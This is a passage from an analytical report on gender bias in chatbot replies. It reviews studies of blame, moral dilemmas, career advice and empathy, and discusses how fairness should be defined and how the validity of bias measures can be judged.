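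Imperfect rewriting is unlikely to explain the imbalance. In a check of 50 rewritten posts, 92% showed the intended gender for the user and all showed the intended gender for the other party. Missing the user's gender in 8% of posts would reduce its estimated effect slightly, not by two-thirds.

To explore why verdicts changed, the researchers asked the models to rate the other party on scales from 1 to 10. When the researchers made the other party a woman, the models gave her about half a point more sympathy and rated her as less responsible for the conflict. Changes in sympathy, perceived harm and reasonableness most often accompanied a change of verdict, but the researchers don't claim that these changes caused it.

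The other party is someone the user talks about, as the woman usually was in the early word-swap tests. Chatbots in those tests were ruder when the person under discussion was a woman, but in this one they more often took her side. The reversal is therefore not simply due to newer studies looking at female users instead of women whom users mention.

### The same question to ten models

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, published in September, tested ten models from nine companies. They asked whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers put each of the four questions to each model 50 times. These are the average answers:

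| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
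| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |

Seven models rated violence against a man as significantly more acceptable than violence against a woman in at least one of the two comparisons, and none showed the reverse. The other three gave the same answer every time. The gap ranged from a tenth of a point for Claude Fable 5 on torture to the full six points for Qwen3.6 on abuse.

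Asking a model the same question fifty times shows how consistently it answers that question, but not how it would answer a similar one. The p-value for Claude Fable 5's gap on torture is 0.022, yet the gap might disappear or reverse if the threat were a pandemic instead of a nuclear war. The word "abuse" also suggests different things depending on the victim. "Abuse a woman" may bring to mind domestic or sexual violence, while "abuse a man" is a less common phrase. This could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 5.5 points for abuse and none for torture.

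Two models sometimes declined to answer, and only when the victim was a woman. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 5 of the same 50, and 3 questions about torturing a woman. The averages exclude these refusals, so if a refusal counts as strong disagreement, the table understates both models' gaps.

The other half of the study gave less consistent results. The models read childlike phrases, such as ones about a doll or a Superman figure, and invented a writer with a name, age and gender. Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed "boyish" phrases to girls more often than "girlish" phrases to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite, and the other five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result was no longer significant when the researchers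 left out three control phrases that state the writer's gender. These guesses show how models apply stereotypes, but neither pattern means that a model treats girls or boys worse.

Bolzoni and Capraro conclude that a bias found in one model can't be assumed to exist in others. Their data support this for the guesses about writers and for the size of the gap in the dilemmas, but the direction of that gap was the same in every model that had one.

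### Career advice and sympathy

The evidence for a gap is weaker when users ask for ordinary help. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. They attributed each request to eight kinds of user, such as "a younger male immigrant professional", which combined two ages, two genders and two national backgrounds. Neither model refused any request.

The researchers measured sentiment with VADER and used word lists to count polite expressions and hedges such as "might" and "perhaps". They compared pairs of user types but did not report overall results for women and men. Averaging the four female and four male types gives:

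| Measure | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men | Llama, women | Llama, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Polite expressions | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Hedges | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

GPT-4's averages for women and men were close. Llama's replies to women were less positive and more hesitant than its replies to men, but also more polite. The largest shortfall in sentiment was for older immigrant women, who averaged 0.55, compared with 0.69 for older immigrant men and 0.75 for younger immigrant men. The difference between older immigrant women and younger immigrant men had a p-value of 0.047.

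That result disadvantages women, but it is weak evidence of a gender effect because the two groups also differ in age. The paper's other headline result, that GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older US-born women, has the same problem. The researchers also made 224 comparisons, across 28 pairs of user types, four measures and two models, and about 11 of them would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they describe the results as exploratory.

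The differences are also small in practice. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but its averages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, as they would be if hedges were counted and averaged over 30 replies. In that case, GPT-4 used 12 hedges in 30 replies to older US-born women and 22 in 30 replies to younger US-born men. Both models were already old when tested, so the results are little evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026.

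Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, took 300 short accounts of emotional experiences that people had written for an earlier survey and combined them with 315 descriptions of the user, built from age, culture and gender. Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash replied to each combination.

A program called EPITOME scored three aspects of empathy from 0 to 2: emotional reaction (expressing warmth or concern), interpretation (showing an understanding of the experience) and exploration (asking about what the user left unsaid). The researchers compared each identity with replies to a user of unstated gender. Subtracting the results for men from those for women gives the gender gaps:

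| Model | Emotional reaction | Interpretation | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | +0.110 | +0.011 | +0.095 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.028 | 0.000 | −0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.056 | +0.085 | −0.012 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.087 | +0.033 | +0.029 |

All four models expressed slightly more emotion toward women, and did so again when the researchers stated only the user's gender, without an age or culture. The gender gap in the other two aspects had no consistent direction across the two tests. The largest gap is about a twentieth of the scale, and the paper does not test women against men directly. A scoring error of a few hundredths that differed by gender could produce the smaller gaps.

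The set-up was also unnatural. The user opened with a line such as "I am a 0-17 age category, Protestant Europe culture and male gender" and asked the model, "Who am I?" A model might respond more strongly to a gender announced this way than to one it infers from a normal conversation.

OpenAI's study of names found no significant gap in the quality of replies. Together with that finding, these results suggest that replies differ much less by gender when users ask for ordinary advice than when they confess something. A more emotional reply is not always better, because a woman who describes a problem at work may want a plan more than sympathy. None of these scores measures whether the reply helped her.

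Women also do worse in some recent tests of other kinds. Bolzoni and Capraro cite a 2025 study by Voutyrakou and Skordoulis, in which GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot wrote policies that treated men as the norm unless the prompt mentioned gender. They also cite a 2026 study by Wölfle and Schmuck, in which ChatGPT reproduced, and sometimes exaggerated, human stereotypes about the warmth and competence of women and men. A model's replies can therefore favor women in quarrels while its other text underrates their ability or overlooks their needs.

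### Why the direction changed

The early and recent studies used different chatbots, messages and scoring tools, and measured different properties. Each of these could explain any difference in their results, but some of these explanations are easier to test than others.

The scoring tools alone probably don't explain the recent results. In the blame study the models gave the verdicts, and in the dilemmas they answered with a number, so no classifier or judge had to interpret a reply. Both studies still found that the models favoured women. The early gap is less certain, because false alarms by the offence classifier may account for part of it. If they do, the change of direction is smaller than it looks.

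Another possible explanation is post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Si and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same scenarios with the same judge. The base version has had no post-training, and the thinking version reasons at length before it replies. The table shows the share of replies that put full blame on the user.

| Version | Intimate: men | Intimate: women | Gap in points | Public: gap in points |
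|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.3% | 11.8% | −7.5 | −9.9 |
| Instruct | 48.9% | 23.3% | −25.6 | −12.9 |
| Thinking | 71.5% | 33.1% | −38.4 | −6.7 |

In intimate conflicts, the gap in blame between men and women grew with post-training. The later versions blamed everyone more, but that does not fully explain the wider gap. The odds of full blame were 1.8 times as high for men as for women in the base version, 3.2 times in the instruct version and 5.1 times in the thinking version. The base version used more punitive words with women (1.55 per reply) than with men (0.48), while the other two versions used more with men.

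This is the most direct evidence that post-training can push a model toward favouring women, but it comes from one small model family. The base version already blamed men more, and in public conflicts the blame gap did not grow steadily. A base model is not trained to give advice, so some of its replies may not have addressed the user's question. OpenAI's study of names found that reinforcement learning reduced harmful gender stereotypes. Both findings can be true, since training might remove stereotypes about jobs while making a model more protective of women in a quarrel.

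It is also possible that the models did not change direction. People who insult women in casual talk may still judge harm to a woman more severely. Bolzoni and Capraro cite 2016 experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman and punished women more lightly. Sharma and colleagues note that favourable views of women overlap with benevolent sexism, which presents women as needing protection. A chatbot that imitated people perfectly could therefore be ruder about women on Twitter and kinder to them in a moral dispute.

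The published studies cannot distinguish this explanation from a real change in the models, because the recent studies used both different messages and different measures from the early ones. Nobody in these studies gave a current chatbot the old Twitter messages or scored an early chatbot's replies for blame. The early systems could hardly have given a sensible verdict on a long confession, but researchers could easily send Liu and colleagues' message pairs to a current model and score the replies for both offence and sympathy toward the person mentioned. Kinder replies about women would suggest that the models have changed. If the same model favoured women only when judging conflicts, the kind of message would be the better explanation.

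Such a test should include the latest models, because even a recent result may not hold for the next release. The newest model in these studies, Claude Fable 5 from June 2026, had some of the smallest gaps in the dilemmas among the models that showed any. Claude Sonnet 4.6, its predecessor in the same test, was only four months older and had a gap of 5.5 points on abuse.

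## When does a difference in replies count as unfair treatment?

The earliest word-swap tests found that chatbots were ruder about women, and tests from 2026 found that chatbots blame men more for the same behaviour. Neither difference is necessarily unfair. For example, a doctor who asks only female patients about pregnancy is not treating men unfairly. Researchers have used at least four definitions of when a difference between replies counts as bias, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

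### Four definitions and one pair of replies

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm a woman and I start work in an X-ray department on Monday. Any advice?" The chatbot consistently tells women, "Congratulations! If you want to become a parent, ask about the lower radiation limit during pregnancy," and tells men, "Congratulations! Ask for a radiation badge and wear it every day."

The pregnancy advice is reasonable because many countries set a stricter limit for pregnant workers. But the woman's reply leaves out the badge, which she needs as much as the man does.

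Liu and colleagues call a chatbot fair when the average score is the same for both groups. The chatbot is fair on offensiveness because neither reply is offensive. It is also fair on sentiment, because "Congratulations" is the only clearly emotional word in either reply and one word can't reach their 0.8 cutoff. But it is unfair in its use of family words, because "parent" is on their list.

Smith and Williams, in *Hi, my name is Martha*, define bias as any measurable difference in the words or topics of the conversation. Under this definition the chatbot is biased, and the pregnancy advice is as much evidence of bias as the missing badge. They chose such a strict definition because a name has no necessary connection with a person's job or interests. They concede in a footnote that some people may want a chatbot to respond to the identity they have shared, and may feel erased if it doesn't.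 Ideally, they write, users could choose. The definition is harder to defend for the X-ray question, because the user stated her gender and may have wanted the chatbot to consider it.

Smith and colleagues also call any difference between groups a bias, but they hold that whether it is harmful must be decided separately for each identity term and each use. A hospital that runs the chatbot might keep the pregnancy advice and add the badge. The developer of a general assistant might decide that nobody should hear about pregnancy unless they ask.

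OpenAI's study of names counts only differences that reinforce a harmful stereotype. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, describe the method in full. An LLM judge receives the replies to two users who differ only in name, without learning which user got which. It then decides whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the opposite assignment would be, or whether neither would. The score is

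net harmful stereotypes = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it.

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. Suppose the chatbot gives the pregnancy reply to 60% of women and 10% of men, and the badge reply to everyone else. Suppose also that the judge considers it a harmful stereotype to give women pregnancy advice and men badge advice.

1. The woman gets the pregnancy reply and the man gets the badge reply in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs.
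2. The replies are the other way round in 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of pairs.
3. The net score is 50%, the same as the difference between 60% and 10%.

If women and men each got the pregnancy reply half the time, 25% of pairs would fit the stereotype and 25% would reverse it, for a net score of zero. But the score is also zero if the judge rates the pregnancy advice as harmless, however large the difference between women and men, so the result depends on what the judge counts as harmful. This pair might not reach the judge, because the researchers filtered out the small fraction of messages and replies that imply the user's gender.

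They had good reason to hide who received which reply. When they gave the judge this information, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the recipient labels. The judges in GAMA-Bench, the 2026 test of blame, however, were given the user's gender.

None of these definitions separates the defensible difference, the pregnancy advice, from the indefensible one, the missing badge, but comparing the quality of the replies could. Eloundou and colleagues also had their judge rate replies on nine criteria, including completeness and "tone and politeness", and found no significant differences between replies to women's and men's names. This is some evidence that ChatGPT was not ruder to female users in 2024, at least as a language model judges politeness.

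### Reasonable differences

Liu and colleagues criticise earlier studies for counting the gendered words in a text, which they say "confuses gender bias with reasonable differences between genders". For example, a reply about somebody's mother will naturally contain "she".

The objection that a difference in replies may be justified mostly doesn't apply to the paper's offence measure, since it is hard to think of a good reason to insult women more often than men. It does apply to the word counts. A reply that mentions parental leave to a pregnant woman uses a family word for a sensible reason, and some words on the family list, such as "maternal", are themselves gendered. Sentiment is in between, because a reply about a frightening situation may reasonably be more negative if the situation is more dangerous for a woman.

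In their follow-up, Liu, Wang and colleagues warn that forcing a chatbot to treat the genders identically can produce replies such as "he gave birth to a baby". They distinguish reasonable gender features, such as the word "actress", from biased ones, such as "jealous" in "I'm sure she's a little jealous". However, their filter for unbiased sentences rejects any sentence with a career or family word, so it would discard the X-ray advice for containing "parent". It might well keep a sentence they consider reasonable, about an actress "famous for her natural beauty", which a critic could call a stereotype. They note that other researchers can train the system on a different definition of bias, though the method still requires someone to choose that definition.

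Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that no measure of bias makes sense until the researcher states what an unbiased result would be. This reference could be equality, real employment figures or the data a model learned from. For two groups, their measure adds up the distances from the reference:

bias = |p_m − r_m| + |p_f − r_f|

Here p_m and p_f are the shares of some association that go to men and women, and r_m and r_f are the shares in the reference. In the first word-swap study, 38% of the generative chatbot's family words came in replies to male-framed messages and 62% in replies to female-framed ones. Measured against equal shares, the bias is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24, which is relevant to whether the chatbot should talk this way. If the human replies in the training data were split 40% to 60%, the bias relative to those data would be only 0.04, which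 is relevant to whether training made the imbalance worse.

A stated reference also helps with the recent findings about blame. Even if a man's violence is, on average, more dangerous, that can't justify the whole difference between the standards applied to men and women. A stricter standard for men based on physical danger would produce the largest gap for violence, but in GAMA-Bench the gap was larger for invasion of privacy, where strength is irrelevant, than for mild violence.

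### Who is harmed, and how

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explain what is wrong with the behaviour they measure. About 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. Some papers' measurements also did not match the harms they stated. Thirty papers mentioned allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs, loans or other resources unfairly, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Most papers measured representational harms, such as stereotypes and demeaning language, or mere correlations.

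The 2019 version of *Does Gender Matter?* warned that if a system discriminates, "the user experience will be adversely affected". Blodgett and colleagues use this as one of their examples, objecting that it does not say what the bad experience would be or who would have it. They add in an appendix that another sentence in the paper made its motivation somewhat clearer.

In the 2020 version, Liu and colleagues wrote instead that "some underprivileged groups of users can be offended". They identify a victim and a harm here, but in their experiment they mostly changed the person under discussion, not the user. The harm would occur if women took offence at insulting replies about other women, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

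A complete claim of unfair treatment would link the measured difference to its effect on a person. A woman who asks for help with a colleague called Sarah might read a sneer about Sarah's sex and feel that it applies to her too. A man might read many such replies and think less of his female colleagues. A woman might stop using a work tool because its replies are condescending, and lose time that her male colleagues save. The last is an allocational harm. Each case would need different evidence.

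Blodgett and colleagues also want researchers to involve the people whom a system affects. Smith and colleagues did this in part. More than two dozen people, many of them members of the groups concerned, contributed to their list of identity terms, but that is different from judging the replies.

Measuring differences before anyone has a theory of harm can reveal problems that nobody predicted. Nobody had predicted that a chatbot would say "I'm sorry to hear that" to an autistic father, and a search limited to known harms could have missed it. This is a reason to use a broad definition to find suspicious replies, but not to call every difference it finds unfair.

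### What a result should help someone decide

A measurement can also be accurate but of little use. Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, call a measure actionable if its results let people make informed decisions. They ask researchers to state the measure's purpose, what they mean by bias, the score's possible and ideal values, where the measure applies and how reliable it is. In a separate review, also of 146 papers, they found that intended use and reliability were often unclear or missing.

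Their example of useful results comes from Amazon's experimental program for screening job applicants, which ranked women lower. Amazon knew that the program penalised the word "women's" and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés. It first tried to neutralise those terms, then gave up on using the program to rank people and kept a weaker version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Applicants and regulators did not know about the bias at the time, so they could not act on it.

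An offence gap of 3.3 percentage points is much less useful to a developer because the same gap could have different causes, each needing a different fix. If the extra replies insult women, the developer should remove similar insults from the training data. If they contain harmless swearing, the developer needs a better classifier. If they are responses to odd messages such as "oh my goddess", the developer needs to rewrite the messages.

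The ideal value also needs a justification. Liu and colleagues state an ideal gap of zero, but their retrained chatbot reached it while giving offensive replies to both groups 23% of the time. Delobelle and colleagues mention the four-fifths rule from American hiring, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The original generative chatbot gave inoffensive replies to 59.9% of female-framed messages and 63.2% of male-framed ones, a ratio of 0.95. It would easily pass the four-fifths rule but clearly fails the test of equal averages. Nothing about insults makes 80% the right threshold, but choosing zero also requires a reason.

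### Ten kinds of evidence

Even with a clear definition, a researcher has to show that the score measures what the definition describes. Jacobs and Wallach list one form of reliability and seven forms of validity. Bommasani and Liang turned a similar list into eight practical tests and applied them to their own measures of bias. They left out repeat measurement and discriminant validity, and added agreement between human labellers and sensitivity to settings. Together, the lists contain ten kinds of evidence, which this report applies to the claim that a chatbot is ruder about women.

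| Kind of evidence | What it requires | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Repeating the measurement gives the same result | The same chatbot shows a similar gap with fresh messages |
| Agreement between labellers | Different people assign the same labels | Readers agree on which replies are rude |
| Sensitivity | Small changes of method barely matter | The gap survives a new word list or cutoff |
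| Face validity | The results look plausible | Flagged replies look rude to an ordinary reader |
| Content validity | The score covers the whole construct and nothing else | Condescension counts and friendly swearing doesn't |
| Convergent validity | The score agrees with trusted measures of the same thing | People who can't see the gender find the same gap |
| Discriminant validity | The score doesn't track something else | The gap isn't due to the word "she" or to longer replies |
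| Predictive validity | The score predicts related facts | Chatbots with larger gaps draw more complaints of sexism |
| Hypothesis validity | The score supports sensible hypotheses | Training on more hostile talk about women widens the gap |
| Consequential validity | Using the score has good effects | Closing the gap leads to better replies for women |

The offence gap in the first word-swap study looks repeatable, because its standard error implies that another 300,000 messages from the same source would give almost the same figure. The gap is far steadier than a teacher rating that Jacobs and Wallach describe, in which a formula gave a respected teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. It is less clear whether the gap would appear with a different method. Liu and colleagues used only one offence classifier, and Akyürek and colleagues found that swapping one toxicity tool for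 another could reverse a gap between texts about women and men.

No one labelled the chatbots' replies by hand in that study, so there is no evidence that people would agree on the labels. Bommasani and Liang had five researchers label 40 passages and measured their agreement at 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers only had to label which gender a passage associated with a profession, and condescension is harder to label.

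Some of the flagged replies, such as "She's a bitch", are plainly rude, but the high overall offence rate is harder to believe. When Bommasani and Liang got the surprising result that Wikipedia associates librarians more with men, they attributed it to articles about senior posts, such as Librarian of Congress, which men have mostly held. Examining the flagged replies in a similar way would have shown whether the high offence rate was real.

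The measure has weak content validity. Liu and colleagues call it "politeness", but the classifier only detects offensive language, and "How sweet of them to let her have a go" is impolite without being offensive. Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether a measure's calculation has the right structure. An offence rate counts a threat and a mild swear word equally, so a chatbot that swore at men and threatened women could have the same rate for both.

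The classifier and VADER both rated replies to female-framed messages as worse, which is modest evidence of convergent validity. But tools can produce similar results because they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend, which might agree closely because they all count arrests instead of crimes. Many toxicity tools may share flaws too, because they were trained on related sets of labelled comments.

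Human ratings are better evidence, and they mostly agreed with the LLM judge in both GAMA-Bench and OpenAI's study of names. Eloundou and colleagues also got similar results from two ways of giving ChatGPT a name, with a correlation of 0.97. However, these studies measured blame and stereotypes, not rudeness about women.

Poor discriminant validity can do serious damage. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that chose patients for extra medical care by predicting their costs. Only 18% of the patients it chose were Black, because Black patients with the same needs had less access to care and so had cost less. In chatbot studies, an offensiveness score could similarly reflect, in part, the word "she". The published word-swap studies did not rescore the replies with their gendered words swapped, which would have tested for this.

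Predictive evidence for chatbots is missing altogether. Bommasani and Liang found that their scores for 104 professions correlated with US employment figures from 1900 to 2000, while some rival measures showed no correlation or a negative one. An equivalent test for chatbots would use complaints, ratings or the number of women who stop using the product. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

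The evidence from testing hypotheses is mixed, since balancing the training dialogues narrowed the gap on Twitter data but widened it on Reddit data. On consequences, Bommasani and Liang report that HELM, a widely used benchmark for language models, has adopted their measures. Adoption alone doesn't show that anyone benefited, and they leave the effects for later study.

### When an imperfect measure is good enough

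A developer might reply that no measure will ever pass all ten tests, and that a flawed one can still show whether a chatbot is improving. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high will still show that someone has lost weight. For chatbots,

measured change in the gap = real change + (error in the new gap − error in the old gap).

Suppose a classifier's false alarms add 1.8 points to every measured gap. If an update raises the real gap from 0 to 2 points, the measured gap rises from 1.8 to 3.8. Both measurements are 1.8 points too high, but the difference between them is still the correct 2 points. The argument therefore holds when the classifier makes the same errors before and after the update.

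An update that changes the chatbot's style can break this condition. If the new version uses "she" more often, the false alarms might add 3 points instead of 1.8, and the chatbot would appear to get worse by 1.2 points with no real change. Longer replies could have the same effect. The change must also be larger than the variation between two training runs of the same design, which few studies have measured.

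Comparing OpenAI's models before and after reinforcement learning is a good use of an imperfect measure. An early version of GPT-4o mini interpreted "What is 44:4" as a ratio of adults to infants for a user called Melissa, and as a question about chromosomes and genetic algorithms for one called Anthony. The finished model gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. The early model made more random errors, but these fit a stereotype as often as they reverse it, so they largely cancel out in the net score. Eloundou and colleagues found at least a threefold reduction in bias after reinforcement learning, and the judge's errors would have to change a great deal to produce a difference that large.

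The argument fails when developers train a system to improve the score itself. Bommasani and Liang examined eight methods for removing bias from word embeddings. All eight reduced bias on the measure their designers had targeted, but seven increased it on Bommasani and Liang's own measure. Bommasani and Liang deliberately give no procedure for training a system on their measure because they doubt the result would be less harmful. A developer who repairs a chatbot can take a similar precaution by reserving one measure, or a group of human readers, only for checking the result.
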